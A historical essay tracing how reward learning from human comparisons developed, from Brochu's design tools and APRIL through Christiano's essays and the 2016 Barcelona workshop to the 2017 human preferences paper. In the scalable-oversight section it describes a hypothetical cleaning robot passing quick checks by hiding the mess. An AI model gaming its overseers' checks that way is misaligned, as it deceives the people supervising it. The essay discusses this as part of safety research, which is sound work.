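In 2007 Eric Brochu and colleagues built a system for people who know how they want a computer-generated image to look but don't know which settings will produce that look. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) explains how it works. The system shows an image, and the user ranks it against earlier ones. The program then fits a hidden utility to the rankings using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value for each possible setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Next it shows the image with the largest expected improvement on the best so far. Brochu and colleagues'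 2010 paper, which Christiano and colleagues cite, turned this approach into a design tool for procedural animation, in which a program generates movement from a set of parameters.

Brochu's system already had a model of a person's preferences, learned from comparisons, and a rule for choosing the next question. It had no agent, since the user was judging the output of a fixed program with adjustable settings. Its users were doing interactive machine learning, as they responded to each result and soon saw the next. But Brochu and colleagues presented the 2007 work at NIPS, a machine learning conference, and the 2010 tool at a symposium on computer animation, so by venue their work falls outside the narrow HCI tradition.

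### APRIL and the choice of what to show

In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues aimed to reduce the number of rankings their 2011 method needed. They say their approach was inspired by Brochu's 2007 system and by a recommender system by Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier that learned what a customer wanted from a series of choices.

In APRIL the expert compares each new demonstration with the best one so far. Many different sets of weights may fit the answers, so the program considers all of them and asks how good the better of the two demonstrations is likely to be. If **u** is the new demonstration and **u**\* the best so far, it looks for the highest value of

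E*w*[max(⟨*w*, **u**⟩, ⟨*w*, **u**\*⟩)],

where ⟨*w*, **u**⟩ is the score of **u** under the weights *w* and E*w* is the average over all weights that fit.

This rule can favour a risky candidate over a safe one with a higher average, because the robot can fall back on its best demonstration so far if the expert dislikes the new one. Suppose that demonstration is worth 5 points, one candidate is certainly worth 5.5, and another is equally likely to be worth 2 or 8. The second candidate averages only 5, but its value under the rule is (5 + 8)/2 = 6.5, since the robot would keep the old demonstration rather than accept the 2. APRIL therefore shows the second candidate first.

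Akrour and colleagues could not simply replace Brochu's image settings with the weights of a robot's neural network. The expert's preferences depend on the robot's behaviour, which can change abruptly with the weights, and nobody knows how to compute the weights that produce a desired behaviour. They therefore kept their 2011 description of behaviour for learning the preferences and searched for policies separately. They also had to approximate the rule by fitting one scoring function as if the expert had preferred the new demonstration and another as if the expert had preferred the old one.

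APRIL was tested on Mountain Car and on a version of the chemotherapy problem, with a program in place of the expert. On both tasks it needed about 15 comparisons to match inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a demonstration by an expert. Each comparison supplied a single yes-or-no answer, so APRIL used very little information, although the answers came from a fixed rule.

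The expert still had to watch entire demonstrations. Akrour and colleagues noted that an expert might dislike a demonstration because of one part, and proposed learning preferences over fragments as future work.

### Short clips from the same starting point

Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, at Oregon State University, were already using short clips of behaviour in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). The agent showed an expert two clips that began in the same state, and the expert chose the better one. The clips lasted 10 or 20 time steps in most tasks and 300 in a bicycle-riding task, where that came to a few seconds of riding. Wilson and colleagues argued that people would find pairs of short clips easy to assess, and they criticised the 2011 method of Akrour and colleagues for requiring long demonstrations.

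Their model does not contain a reward function. It assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever clip is closer to what that policy would have done. If *d*(A) and *d*(B) are the expected distances of the two clips from the target policy's behaviour, the probability that the expert chooses A is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((*d*(B) − *d*(A))/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets how often the expert makes mistakes. With σ = 1, an expert who sees clips at distances 2 and 3 chooses the closer one 84% of the time. If the distances are equal, the choice is a coin toss. The Bradley–Terry model does the same job with a slightly different curve.

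The program uses the answers to work out how probable each possible target policy is. It does this by drawing a large sample of policies, and it adopts the most probable one in the sample. The method has no separate reinforcement learning stage.

The program also uses this sample to choose its questions. It can draw two policies at random and ask about a situation in which they behave differently, or it can use a slower strategy and estimate how much each possible question would change its beliefs. In Mountain Car, 50 questions chosen by the slower strategy were more useful than 500 random ones. Careful selection made little difference on the bicycle task or on a task in which a two-part robot swings itself into a handstand. The handstand needed only 25 questions even when they were chosen at random.

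Wilson and colleagues used an automated expert that compared each clip with the behaviour of a policy they had designed by hand. Its choices, including its mistakes, followed their model's assumptions, so the results are weak evidence about people, who may not have a target policy in mind. The experiments did not test the plausible claim that short clips suit human judges.

### Users who make mistakes

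In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues concentrated on unreliable judges. The user again compares a new demonstration with the best one so far, partly from memory, and the program again learns a linear utility, but it now allows for the user's errors. It assumes that the user always chooses correctly when the true difference between two demonstrations is larger than some threshold δ. Below the threshold, the chance of a correct choice falls linearly to 50% as the difference shrinks to zero, so a difference of half the threshold gives 75%. Because δ is unknown, the program averages over a range of values.

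For two tasks, a 25-cell grid and balancing a pole on a cart, Akrour and colleagues used the learned utility as the reward for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, much as RLHF does. The grid took 30 comparisons and the pole only 2. For a simulated bicycle, they searched directly for a good policy, which took 15 comparisons. Wilson and colleagues had needed about 15 questions for the pole and 20 for the bicycle, though the tasks were not set up in quite the same way.

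Akrour and colleagues varied both how reliable the simulated user was and how reliable the program believed the user to be. When the program underestimated a competent user, it learned more slowly and kept showing poor demonstrations that were hard to tell apart, so the user made more mistakes. They had not expected this. The same may well happen with people, who can also get bored, but the users here were simulated.

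They also taught Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, to reach a target position such as a raised hand. This took 10 comparisons in a simple version of the task and 24 in a harder one. They do not specify whether a person or a program judged the movements. A year earlier, the group had tested a related method on the small e-puck robot with a human expert as the judge (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2013, *On-board Robot Interactive Training*).

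### Ratings instead of comparisons

In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) at the Technical University of Darmstadt asked people to rate executions numerically. They accepted that people are better at relative judgments than absolute ones, but a comparison between two executions gives only one bit of information. They cited the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when judging something on a single dimension, enough to distinguish roughly 3 to 15 levels. Ratings can also show that one execution is far better than another.

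In the main experiment, a robot arm with a five-fingered hand had to pick up a box filled with metal without seeing it. After each batch of 15 grasps, a Gaussian process used the forces at the fingertips to predict how a person would rate each grasp. The program asked the person for a rating only when its uncertainty about a grasp was large compared with the noise in the person's ratings. For each rating, the robot repeated the grasp and the person scored it between −1,000 and 1,000. A reinforcement learning algorithm then updated the policy using the predicted ratings.

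The robot learned to grasp the box in all three trials of 150 grasps. In the first two, the person gave 6 and 12 ratings. The third took 27 because a joint in the thumb failed partway through, and the robot had to find a new grip and needed ratings for grasps unlike any it had tried before. Daniel and colleagues also wrote a simple reward function by hand for comparison. With it, the robot learned to lift the box reliably but not to keep it upright.

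They then reused the reward model from the first trial to train the robot to grasp a wooden pestle, and it learned a reliable grasp without new ratings. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score that the model had captured something about good grasps in general, although the pestle was similar in size to the box and there was only one trial. Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2015) later added a rule for choosing which attempts to ask about and tested it on a real robot that had to swing up a pendulum.

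The grasping experiment is the best evidence in this line of work that a few human judgments could train a real robot. It worked partly because the reward model had little to learn, since its input was only a few fingertip forces that Daniel and colleagues had chosen. They explicitly left the problem of finding good features to others.

### References to HCI

The six main papers discussed above differ widely in how much they draw on research about people teaching machines.

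| Paper | Brochu's design tools | Agents and robots trained by people |
|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Cited for a search method that would not work here | None |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2011 | None | None |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Named as an inspiration | None |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | None | None |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Credited as the first system of its kind | TAMER, as related work |
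| Daniel and colleagues, 2014 | None | TAMER and *Policy Shaping*, as related work; Thomaz and Breazeal, on noisy ratings |

None of the six papers cites Picbreeder, Crayons or any other tool that lets end users train a classifier. Wilson and colleagues justified their short clips in terms of "expert usability", a standard HCI concern, but didn't refer to any HCI research. They could have reached that idea by imagining themselves in the expert's place.

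Brochu's work is the most substantial link between this research and interactive tools. Akrour and colleagues named it as an inspiration for APRIL, and in 2014 they wrote that, to their knowledge, Brochu had been the first to investigate the kind of loop they were using. However, their 2011 method already learned a score from an expert's rankings, and the 2011 paper cited Brochu only to explain why one of his techniques did not apply. The learned score would therefore probably have appeared without his tools. In 2012 they took up the idea of choosing demonstrations by their expected benefit, but they adapted the formula from the recommender system, not from Brochu's tools.

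TAMER entered this literature later and had less effect on it. By 2014 Akrour and colleagues were describing it as sharing the motivations of preference-based reinforcement learning, but their method did not depend on it. They mainly used it for contrast, because a TAMER trainer judges the last few actions, while their own user judged a long stretch of behaviour.

Daniel and colleagues made more use of research on human teachers. They cited Thomaz and Breazeal, along with a later study by Maya Cakmak and Thomaz, for the finding that people's ratings of actions are noisy, and gave this as their reason for modelling the reward as a probability distribution instead of a fixed function. The finding influenced the design, or at least how they justified it, though they would have had good reason to choose a probabilistic model anyway, since the robot used its uncertainty to decide when to ask for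 a rating. They took their rules for picking questions from a 2011 machine learning paper that Brochu had co-written, so they drew on his work on optimisation even though they did not cite his design tools.

Contact with HCI researchers became more visible once these methods existed. In 2015 Michèle Sebag, who had worked on all of the Akrour papers, gave a talk under the joint heading of the French artificial intelligence association and the French-speaking HCI association. The slides, *Programmation* (Sebag, 2015), listed Brochu's visual rendering and Knox's robotics beside the group's own work, together with a 1996 project by Michael Herdy on optimising the taste of coffee. Sebag was by then presenting all of them as one way of programming with a human in the loop. Akrour had finished a doctorate in 2014 and, according to *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (Akrour, 2024),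 moved to Darmstadt to work with Jan Peters, one of the researchers behind the grasping robot.

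## How alignment researchers came to learned rewards and met interactive learning researchers, 2014 to early 2017

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people want, including systems that may one day be more capable than the people supervising them. One of these researchers, Paul Christiano, later became the first author of the 2017 paper. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote a blog about what he called "AI control", where he worked out much of the logic of RLHF without mentioning TAMER or HCI. The first documented contact between alignment researchers and the interactive machine learning community came later, in 2016.

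### Christiano's essays on human feedback

In *Efficient feedback*, on the website Arbital, Christiano imagined training a program to answer questions in ordinary language. The usual method is to collect answers written by people and reward the program for matching them. He objected that a good answer gets no reward if it differs from the human one, and that the program learns to answer as a person would, even when it would be better to use formulaic language or admit that it doesn't know.

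People could instead score the program's own answers, but this takes a lot of human work. Scores for one program's answers are of little use for training another, whereas one set of labelled photographs can train many image classifiers. People also have to keep scoring the same program, because its answers change as it learns.

Christiano's first remedy was to train an evaluator to predict people's ratings and, in parallel, train the question-answering program on those predictions. The evaluator is a reward model and the program is a policy, so this is the basic structure of RLHF. He thought the idea was simple but suspected it would be hard to make work well. His example was closer to a modern chatbot than the 2017 paper's video games and simulated robots were.

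He was unsure whether the evaluator should learn scores or comparisons. Comparisons had an advantage because people might want to become stricter as the program improved. Someone might give an answer seven out of ten early in training and four out of ten a month later, and an evaluator trained on the old scores would then be wrong. The same person would probably still prefer that answer to a worse one. Knox and Stone had noticed the same difficulty in 2009, but anyone who collects ratings of an improving learner for long enough is likely to notice it, so the resemblance is poor evidence that he got the idea from them.

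Christiano's other two remedies were active learning, in which the program picks the cases a person should label, and semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. He described both as standard topics in machine learning and spent a section explaining how research on them for AI control might differ from existing work. Both topics were familiar to him because his doctorate was in learning theory, the mathematical study of what programs can learn from data (AXRP podcast, 2021).

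Christiano named no earlier system with a learned evaluator, although TAMER, Akrour's simulated robots and the Darmstadt grasping robot all had one. He probably didn't know about TAMER or didn't think it was relevant. He wrote that it would be better to apply existing techniques directly if they were good enough, and someone who knew about TAMER would have had an obvious reason to discuss it there. The omission alone would be weak evidence, because blog posts often have few references.

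Christiano most likely wrote *Efficient feedback* in 2015 or January 2016. Arbital's copy of the essay has no date, but he included it in an index of posts copied from his blog, and he last edited the Alignment Forum's version of that index page on 2 February 2016. He could have added posts to the index without editing the page itself, but it does not include his May 2016 essay *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning*.

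An older idea on the blog resembles TAMER even more closely. Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents, which, like TAMER's agents, take whichever action they expect their overseer to rate most highly. He was interested in them because they need not pursue long-term goals of their own, which he thought would make them safer.

#### From scores to comparisons

By the time he wrote *Optimizing with comparisons*, also on Arbital, Christiano had come to prefer comparisons. When he imagined being the rater, scoring a single action felt very hard, because the right score depended on what the system was capable of and what else it could have done. The scores would have to be sensitive enough to reward small improvements and also extremely consistent with one another, and he doubted that people could manage both.

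He wrote a comparison as a function *C*(*a*, *a′*), which is positive when *a* is the better output and negative when *a′* is, so that *C*(*a*, *a′*) = −*C*(*a′*, *a*). If the person's choices follow a hidden score *V*, then

*C*(*a*, *a′*) = *V*(*a*) − *V*(*a′*),

and the best output is the one with the highest score.

People's choices don't always fit such a score. Someone might prefer a short answer to a detailed one, the detailed one to a cautious one, and the cautious one to the short one. No answer is best, because each loses to another. Christiano's solution was to treat the comparison as a game between two players, each of whom submits an answer and wins if the person prefers it. A program that always gave the short answer would lose every time to one that gave the cautious answer. The safest strategy is to submit each answer a third of the time, since an opponent can then do no better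 than break even. The same program can play both sides during training.

The 2017 method is less general than the plan in this essay, because the hidden scores in its Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a circle of preferences like this one. But Christiano had already suggested learning to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer and then training an "actor" on the predictions. He thought this was probably the most important application of comparisons.

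The essay also supports the idea that researchers can arrive at comparisons without reading about them. Wilson and colleagues had justified comparisons as convenient for the human judge without citing any HCI research, and Christiano described reaching a similar conclusion by imagining himself doing the rating. He may have left out other influences, but his account is plausible because a few minutes of scoring things is enough to notice the problem.

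### Scalable oversight

In *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, Christiano turned the difficulty of getting enough human feedback into a problem that machine learning researchers could study in experiments without human participants. The agent sees its reward only some of the time but is judged on every attempt. A month later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) presented the same problem to a much wider audience. Christiano was one of its six authors, who acknowledged that this part drew heavily on his essay. The first author, Dario Amodei, was then at Google Brain and later co-wrote the 2017 paper.

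Amodei and colleagues called the broader difficulty *scalable oversight*. Their example was a robot that cleans an office. Its designers may want to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long on every training attempt. The robot therefore has to learn mostly from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and it can pass those by hiding the mess.

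In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the robot would get a few of the detailed evaluations and learn which easier checks predict them. It might find that asking the user "is the room clean?" is a good substitute, and later that looking for dirt usually works too. Sweeping the mess under a rug would make these checks worse predictors of the detailed evaluations, so Amodei and colleagues thought this training might give the robot an incentive to be open about what it had done.

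The first solution they listed was "supervised reward learning", training a model to predict the reward and using it to score the attempts that nobody evaluated. They thought this should be feasible because many reinforcement learning programs already contained something similar, such as the critic in an actor-critic method. They cited the 2014 grasping experiment by Daniel and colleagues as a version with direct human feedback.

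That citation is the earliest firm evidence that Christiano and Amodei knew of a system that learned a reward model from a person's judgments. The cited paper, by Daniel and colleagues, discussed TAMER as related work, but *Concrete Problems* cites neither Knox nor TAMER among its 170 references. It does cite a survey co-written by Stone, but on how agents transfer what they learn from one task to another.

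Amodei and colleagues also proposed a series of experiments. The first would use simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and give the agent a reward on a random 10% of attempts. In the next, the agent would play Atari games and ask for the reward at a few carefully chosen moments. If the agent needed few enough rewards, people could then supply them directly, perhaps for robot locomotion. A year later Christiano and colleagues reported experiments on Atari games and simulated robot locomotion. These used comparisons instead of numerical rewards but otherwise resembled the proposal very closely. Because the two papers share two authors, the resemblance is much stronger evidence of descent than it would usually be.

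Another group took up the problem within six months. Chelsea Finn and colleagues presented an algorithm for semi-supervised reinforcement learning at the NIPS machine learning conference in December 2016. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, called it the first tractable algorithm for this kind of learning. Amodei and colleagues had thanked Finn for helpful discussions. By then, researchers in alignment and deep reinforcement learning were continuing to work on learning from scarce rewards without any visible help from HCI.

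Christiano's description of the subject had changed little by January 2017. In *Scalable AI control*, the slides for a talk, Christiano (2017) said that the key challenge was to produce a reward function. An expert would first train a weak agent, using imitation, "expert feedback" or inverse reinforcement learning. The expert and the agent would then work together to find better decisions, and the process would repeat with stronger agents. He again listed semi-supervised learning among the problems to solve and again did not mention TAMER.

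### The article that joined the two HCI traditions

While Christiano was developing these ideas, researchers in interactive machine learning were bringing their own scattered work together. *Power to the People* had four authors from different parts of the field. Saleema Amershi and Todd Kulesza worked on tools that let end users train and correct classifiers, Maya Cakmak worked on robots that learn from people, and Knox had developed TAMER.

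All four, together with Tessa Lau, had organised a workshop on interactive machine learning at the 2013 IUI conference. The article's story of the biochemists came from an invited talk there. Knox and Stone presented their 2013 paper at the same conference. Researchers from the narrow tradition and those working on TAMER were therefore meeting at the same conference by 2013, a year before the article appeared.

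Amershi and colleagues argued that designers should study users at every stage of building a learning system. They cited work by Cakmak and others, who had tested robots that use active learning to decide what to ask their teachers. The teachers found the constant questions annoying, and some lost track of what they had taught. Christiano, by contrast, discussed active learning as a way to get the most information from each human judgment. Alignment researchers could have learned from the robot tests that the most informative question in theory may be a bad one to ask in practice, because people who have stopped paying attention give worse judgments.

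Christiano's essays and *Concrete Problems* contain no reference to this article. The connection to alignment research came through a different event.

### The Barcelona workshop

That event was a workshop on the future of interactive machine learning, held at NIPS in Barcelona on 9 December 2016. In the first call for papers (Subramanian, 2016), the organisers invited researchers from machine learning, HCI, robotics and cognitive science to submit work on topics including preference learning, adaptive user interfaces and reinforcement learning with a human in the loop.

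On the NIPS website, the workshop's organisers defined interactive machine learning as the study of how intelligent agents solve a task together, often over a series of decisions. By 2016, at least at machine learning conferences, the term had come to cover agents as readily as classifiers like those that designers trained in Crayons by painting pixels. The nineteen organisers included Charles Isbell from the Cobot project, Patrick Pilarski, who had trained the artificial arm, and Kaushik Subramanian, a co-author of *Policy Shaping*.

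Alignment researchers wrote two of the papers. One was by David Krueger, Owain Evans, Jan Leike and John Salvatier, and the other was by David Abel, Salvatier, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Evans. Evans and Leike were at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Leike would be the second author of the 2017 paper. A few months earlier, Isbell, Thomaz and Pilarski had papers accepted at an interactive learning workshop at IJCAI, another AI conference, but none of these six alignment researchers did, so contact between the two groups seems to have been fairly new.

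According to the NIPS workshop programme (2016), both papers were in the same half-hour session of short talks. The seven other papers in the session included a visual tool for steering an image-recognition network while it trains and an analysis of how people teach classifiers with labels and features. Both subjects are close to the narrow HCI tradition, so alignment papers were presented alongside work on tools for training classifiers six months before the 2017 paper appeared.

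Leike may not have attended the interactive learning workshop. He had a paper with Stuart Armstrong the same day in a workshop on reliable machine learning, which was the natural place for alignment work. Krakovna's post on the conference's highlights for long-term AI safety, which she had shown to Leike for comments, included that paper but neither of the two from the interactive learning workshop. Her list was a selection, but it suggests that even people close to Leike did not see the interactive learning workshop as important for alignment.

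#### Paying to see the reward

Krueger, Evans and colleagues later posted a version of the workshop paper online as *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020). It studies an agent that sees its reward only if it accepts a fixed penalty *c*, which represents the effort of the person who supplies the reward. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, including rewards it never sees, minus its total penalties.

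The simplest case is a row of slot machines. If the best machine pays μ\* on average, the agent's expected loss over *n* rounds is

E[Σₜ (μ\* − *R*ₜ + *c* *Q*ₜ)],

where *R*ₜ is the reward in round *t*, and *Q*ₜ is 1 if the agent pays to see it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent has 10,000 rounds to play on two machines that pay 0.7 and 0.5 on average. If it picks one at random and sticks with it, it has an even chance of choosing the worse machine and losing 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000, so its expected loss is 1,000. If about 100 observations would reveal the better machine, they would cost 200 at *c* = 2, which is clearly worth paying. At *c* = 50 they would cost 5,000, so the agent should guess.

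The agent has to plan for all 100 observations together. A single observation would rarely change its choice of machine, so an agent that weighed them one at a time would stop observing too soon. Krueger and colleagues proposed a rule that estimates how many observations it would take to change the agent's choice, multiplies that number by *c*, and compares the result with the expected loss from committing to a machine now. In their tests, the rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more robust to changes in *c*.

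They wrote that TAMER "has a similar motivation" to their work, but that its trainers usually judge the long-term value of an action, whereas their agent observes immediate rewards. They also cited the grasping experiment by Daniel and colleagues and a paper on preference-based reinforcement learning by Wirth and Fürnkranz. Christiano and colleagues cited these three lines of work, among others, the following year.

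Krueger and colleagues almost certainly wrote the passage for the workshop, whose second call for papers set a deadline of 11 November 2016 for final versions. They edited the paper after the workshop, and the version they posted uses the name NeurIPS, which the conference adopted only in 2018. But they cited nothing later than 2015 in their discussion of related work, and they left out the 2017 human preferences paper even though Leike had helped to write it.

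#### Stepping between the agent and the world

The other paper, *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), described ways for a person to guide an agent without knowing how it learns. A program between the agent and its environment lets the person change what the agent observes, replace its rewards or block its actions. Abel and colleagues gave TAMER as an example of a person supplying rewards as the agent acts, and mentioned Daniel and colleagues' robot as a similar case.

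They were most interested in blocking dangerous actions. In their example, an agent moves around a grid that contains pits of lava. When the agent tries to step into one, a person blocks the move, leaving the agent where it was, and gives it a large negative reward. The agent learns to avoid the lava without ever falling in.

They also proved that a person with imperfect knowledge can do this safely. Suppose the person's estimate of each action's long-term value is never wrong by more than β, and the person blocks every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest one. The best action is never blocked, because its estimate is at most β too low and any other action's is at most β too high. Every permitted action is at most 4β worse than the best. If β is 1 and the best action is worth 10, the highest estimate is at least 9, so every permitted action has an estimate of at least 7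 and a true value of at least 6.

Both groups presented their work at a workshop on learning from people, but neither experimented with people. Abel and colleagues used programs instead, explaining that a person in the loop would have a huge amount of work to do and could make training unacceptably slow. Krueger and colleagues' constant *c* doesn't reflect a teacher's boredom or annoyance. The alignment researchers had found the literature on human teachers, but they mainly took from it problems they could study mathematically.

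Evans used the same literature in a talk the following month. His slides, *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, listed three ways to specify what an agent should do. A programmer can write a reward function, the agent can learn from demonstrations, or a person can provide rewards as the agent acts. His examples of the third were TAMER and the work of Daniel and colleagues. He also proposed training a classifier to learn which actions a person blocks and then take over the blocking, so that the person could stop watching. He named Leike, by then at DeepMind as well as Oxford, among his collaborators.

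### Shared supervisors and employers

Olivier Pietquin, who came from outside both alignment research and the TAMER group, also gave an invited talk at the workshop, just before the session with the two alignment papers. The organisers seem to have added him late, since he was not among the five speakers they announced on 3 October. The programme lists no title or abstract for his talk, so it is unclear whether he discussed learned rewards.

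Pietquin's background was in spoken dialogue systems, which hold conversations with people. Researchers in that field need a way to judge whether a conversation went well. In 2016 he and Layla El Asri, one of the workshop's organisers, published a method with other colleagues for learning a reward function from an expert's scores for whole runs of a system. Christiano and colleagues cited that paper in 2017 and thanked both Pietquin and Evans for reading drafts. Dialogue research overlaps with HCI but is a separate field from research on tools for training classifiers, and it offered another route to a learned reward.

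By April 2017 Pietquin was at DeepMind, where he and Todd Hester published a method for speeding up deep reinforcement learning with human demonstrations. Hester had earned his doctorate in Stone's group in Texas in the same period as Knox, so he was well placed to tell his DeepMind colleagues about TAMER, including Leike and Shane Legg, who both co-wrote the 2017 paper. No document shows that he did, and DeepMind already employed hundreds of people.

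A link through Oregon State University is weaker still. Wilson and colleagues worked there, and Kulesza studied there in a group that built tools for end users to correct classifiers. Weng-Keen Wong, who worked with that group, helped to organise the Barcelona workshop. Wilson's and Kulesza's groups could have met, but being at the same university doesn't show that they did.

### What the 2017 authors knew

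The documents from before June 2017 give a different picture for each of the six authors of the human preferences paper.

| Author | Learning a reward from human feedback | TAMER |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Proposed it, probably by early February 2016; cited Daniel and colleagues in June 2016 | No record |
| Dario Amodei | Co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, June 2016 | No record |
| Jan Leike | Co-wrote the paper with Krueger, late 2016 | Discussed in the same paper |
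| Shane Legg | Commented on *Concrete Problems*, June 2016 | No record |
| Tom Brown and Miljan Martic | No record | No record |

Even Leike's knowledge of TAMER is an inference, since one of his co-authors may have written the passage about it, but he very probably read a paper that had his name on it and was only a few pages long. Evans is the better documented link, because he worked on both workshop papers and then chose TAMER as an example for his own talk.

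Before the 2017 paper came out, Christiano could have found TAMER through Daniel and colleagues' references, or heard about it from Evans or Leike. He and Leike were in the same circle by the start of 2017, when both had given feedback on Mallah's survey of AI safety research (2017). He could also have come across TAMER only while writing the paper's related work section.

The Barcelona workshop came too late to be the source of his central idea. He had very probably proposed a learned evaluator, and had argued for training it on comparisons, at least eight months before the workshop's paper deadline. TAMER could have influenced him earlier, perhaps through an unrecorded conversation, but nothing in his essays suggests that it did. The workshop and the people around it could still have affected how the team designed its experiments and which earlier work it credited.

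## The 2017 human preferences paper: its parts, its sources and its citations

Christiano and colleagues posted their human preferences paper on the preprint site arXiv in June 2017, six months after the Barcelona workshop, and presented a revised version at the NIPS conference in December. Three of the six authors worked at DeepMind, and the other three did their work on the paper at OpenAI. Their method fits a reward model to people's choices between video clips and trains a policy on the model's predictions. Akrour's group had already done this for small problems with simple scoring functions. The 2017 team used neural networks, some of which learned to play Atari games from screen pixels.

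### The algorithm

The method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of short clips from the policy's recent behaviour and sends them to a person to compare.
3. The reward model learns to predict the person's choices.

The processes run asynchronously, so the policy keeps training on the reward model's latest predictions while the person watches clips. Each answer changes the reward model, which changes what the policy learns and therefore which clips the person sees later.

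Christiano and colleagues call the behaviour in each clip a *trajectory segment*, a sequence of observations and actions lasting one to two seconds. The person can pick either clip, call it a tie, or answer "can't tell". A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, and the program discards pairs the person could not compare.

#### From choices to rewards

The reward model gives a number to each step of behaviour. To predict a choice, the program adds up these numbers over each clip and puts the two totals, *R*₁ and *R*₂, into the Bradley–Terry model:

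P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. In an invented example with three-step clips, the reward model predicts 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7 for the first clip and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for the second. The totals are 2 and 1, so the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

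The actual algorithm assumes that the person answers at random 10% of the time. The probability is then 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.71.

Training compares these probabilities with the person's answers. The loss for each answer is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the person picks the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.71, or about 0.34. If they pick the second, it is −ln 0.29, or about 1.24. The program adjusts the network to reduce the total loss, so a surprising answer changes the reward model more than an expected one.

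The allowance for random answers matters most when the model's predicted probability is near 0 or 1. Suppose the totals differ by 10 and the person hits the wrong key. Without the allowance, the model gives that answer a probability of about 0.00005, and the loss is 10. With it, the probability is 0.05 and the loss is about 3, so one slip distorts the reward model much less.

The person judges whole clips, but the model has to assign a reward to every step. A single comparison can't show which step made one clip better, but the model can learn this from many comparisons of clips that share some kinds of step and not others. The method also avoids TAMER's problem of delayed key presses, because people can take as long as they like to compare two recorded clips.

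#### Which clips to show

The program trains a group of three reward models, called an *ensemble*, each on a different random sample of the answers, and averages their predictions after putting them on the same scale. To choose its questions, the program draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs, has each model predict the person's choice, and keeps the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most.

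The program chooses which pair of clips to ask about by how much the models' predictions differ, not by how close the average prediction is to 50%. If all three models give the first clip a 50% chance, they all rate the clips as about equally good, and the person's answer would probably improve the models little. If they give the first clip of another pair 10%, 50% and 90%, the average is the same, but at least two of the models are wrong about the person's taste, so the program would ask about this second pair.

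The program requests most of its comparisons early in training. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons come from an untrained policy. The rate of requests then falls to half its initial level after 2 million training steps and to a quarter after 6 million. On Atari, the reward model learns from only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones carry enough weight as the policy's behaviour changes.

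For the first process, Christiano and colleagues used two existing deep reinforcement learning algorithms. For Atari, they used advantage actor-critic, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues had published in 2016. For robotics, they used trust region policy optimisation, which John Schulman and colleagues had published in 2015. Both algorithms adjust the policy directly, an approach that had already worked on problems where the reward function changes during training.

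### Results

The experiments covered eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a reward function, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. They also removed less obvious hints. Ending an episode whenever a robot fell over would reveal that falling matters, so they let episodes continue and had the agent learn a penalty instead. In the Atari games, they covered the score with a black rectangle.

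"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared agents trained on human choices between clips with agents trained on the true reward and agents trained on synthetic choices, made by a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. People averaged 3 to 5 seconds per comparison.

With 700 human answers, the robotics agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward. Human answers were between half as useful as synthetic ones and equally useful, depending on the task. In the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, however, human answers worked considerably better, apparently because people were instructed to prefer robots that stood upright.

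With 1,400 synthetic answers, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward might be easier to learn from, because it also gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward. One of the conference's reviewers found this explanation unsatisfying.

With synthetic answers, the Atari agents matched or nearly matched ordinary training in BeamRider and Pong. In Space Invaders and Breakout they never came that close, though they still improved a great deal. Other agents learned from 5,500 human answers each, which were usually about as good as synthetic ones or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

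In Enduro, a driving game, agents learned better from human preferences than from the game's own reward. The score rises when the player overtakes another car, which an agent driving at random rarely does. The human raters preferred clips in which the agent came closer to overtaking, much as TAMER's trainers could reward partial progress.

Each result with human answers comes from a single run, whereas the other curves average three or five, so small differences between them mean little. The general finding is better supported because it held across many tasks. For each Atari game, people watched about 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which come to 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the 50 million in a training run.

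Human judgment had become affordable. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers, which took about five hours, would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing for one Atari agent cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of answers further would bring diminishing returns.

#### Behaviour without a reward function

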